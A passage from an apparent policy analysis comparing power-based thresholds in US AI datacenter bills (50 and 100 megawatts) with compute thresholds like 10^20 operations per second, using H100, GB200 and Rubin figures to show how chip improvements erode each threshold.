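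A bill on environmental reporting sets a power threshold of 50 megawatts. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the House version, H.R. 9183, on 8 June 2026, according to the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026). The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), covers AI facilities on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" with a combined "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load in excess of 50 megawatts". Operators would report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency on matters such as energy, water, pollution and noise.

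This wording suits a campus much better than "a single datacenter" does, because it would count the tents and buildings at Meta's Prometheus site together if they are adjacent or connected. But "otherwise connected" does not specify what kind of connection counts, and if a fiber link is enough, Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin would be one datacenter.

House leaders referred the bill to two committees. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill is likely to get more attention once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. The same article describes the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have state regulators consider making datacenters above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed that act 417 to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

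Other bills also use 50 megawatts but are less specific about AI. A May bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a "large load facility" by peak demand alone, so it could include a steel mill. A House bill (U.S. Congress) adds up facilities that mostly contain equipment for processing, storing and transmitting data, which describes any datacenter.

To compare these figures with the order's, 10^20 operations per second has to be converted to megawatts:

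megawatts = (10^20 ÷ peak of one chip) × kilowatts per chip ÷ 1,000

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, so it is well above the chip's own rating. In the table, the H100 figure comes from an eight-GPU server and the Rubin figure comes from Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site. The two figures for the GB200, a Blackwell system, come from OpenAI's Abilene site and Meta's GB200 site.

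| Chip | Kilowatts per chip | Megawatts for 10^20 in 16 bits | In 8 bits | In 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.28 | 129 | 64 | no rating |
| GB200, Abilene | 2.06 | 82 | 41 | 21 |
| GB200, Meta | 1.81 | 72 | 36 | 18 |
| Rubin | 2.50 | 62 | 14 | 7 |

When Biden signed the order, a cluster at its threshold would have been well above 100 megawatts if the owner used 16-bit ratings. A cluster of Rubin GPUs at the same threshold is between the 50- and 100-megawatt thresholds if rated in 16-bit format, and far below both if rated in shorter formats.

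The two GB200 figures differ partly because Meta runs its GPUs below full power. The H100 and Abilene figures leave out cooling. If cooling added 20 percent, the Abilene figure would rise from 82 megawatts to 99, and a slightly less efficient site with the same chips would exceed the 100-megawatt threshold. The 2025 order does not specify whether cooling is part of the load "dedicated to" AI.

### How the thresholds change as chips improve

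The next table shows roughly how many chips an owner (or a country, for the TPP limit) could have before reaching each threshold. It uses the Abilene figure for the GB200's power and TPP for the MIRI limit.

| Threshold | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 in 16 bits (2023 order, SB 1047) | 101,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| 790,000,000 TPP (diffusion rule) | 49,900 | 19,800 | 5,600 |
| 16 H100-equivalents (MIRI) | 16 | 6 | 1 |
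| 100 megawatts | 78,400 | 48,500 | 40,000 |
| 50 megawatts | 39,200 | 24,300 | 20,000 |

From the H100 to Rubin, the number of chips needed to form a covered cluster falls by a factor of two under the power thresholds, four under the 16-bit threshold and almost nine under MIRI's TPP limit. A single chip is close to qualifying as a covered cluster under the MIRI limit, and will do so if the next chip's TPP is 81 percent higher than Rubin's.

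For a law about computing capacity, however, power thresholds become outdated fastest. A 50-megawatt site has an 8-bit peak of about 7.8 × 10^19 operations per second with H100s and 3.5 × 10^20 with Rubin GPUs, so each new generation of chips lets an owner do more computing without reaching the threshold. This matters little for a law about electricity or pollution, because a 50-megawatt site puts the same load on the grid whatever chips it uses. Thresholds based on operations also become outdated, though less severely, because better algorithms and data make a model trained with a given number of operations more capable over time, as Scher and colleagues point out.

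Power is the easiest of these measures to check from outside, because utilities know how much they supply and satellite images show substations and cooling equipment. But power is a poor guide to how much computing the chips can do, as Epoch AI's revised estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu shows.

Officials can get an exact count of chips from export licenses without visiting a site. The licenses do not show whether the chips work together or whether the buyer has moved them, and they do not cover chips outside the reach of American rules, such as those Huawei makes for use in China. To apply the kind of peak measure that the order and SB 1047 use, officials need information about both the chips and the network, and the network is almost impossible to observe from outside.

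A power threshold could still help officials decide where to look for large clusters. But to catch a Rubin cluster just large enough to meet the performance threshold when rated in FP4, the power threshold would have to be about 7 megawatts, much lower than those in these laws and bills. A threshold that low would also cover many datacenters that do no AI work, so officials would have to ask each owner what chips it had.
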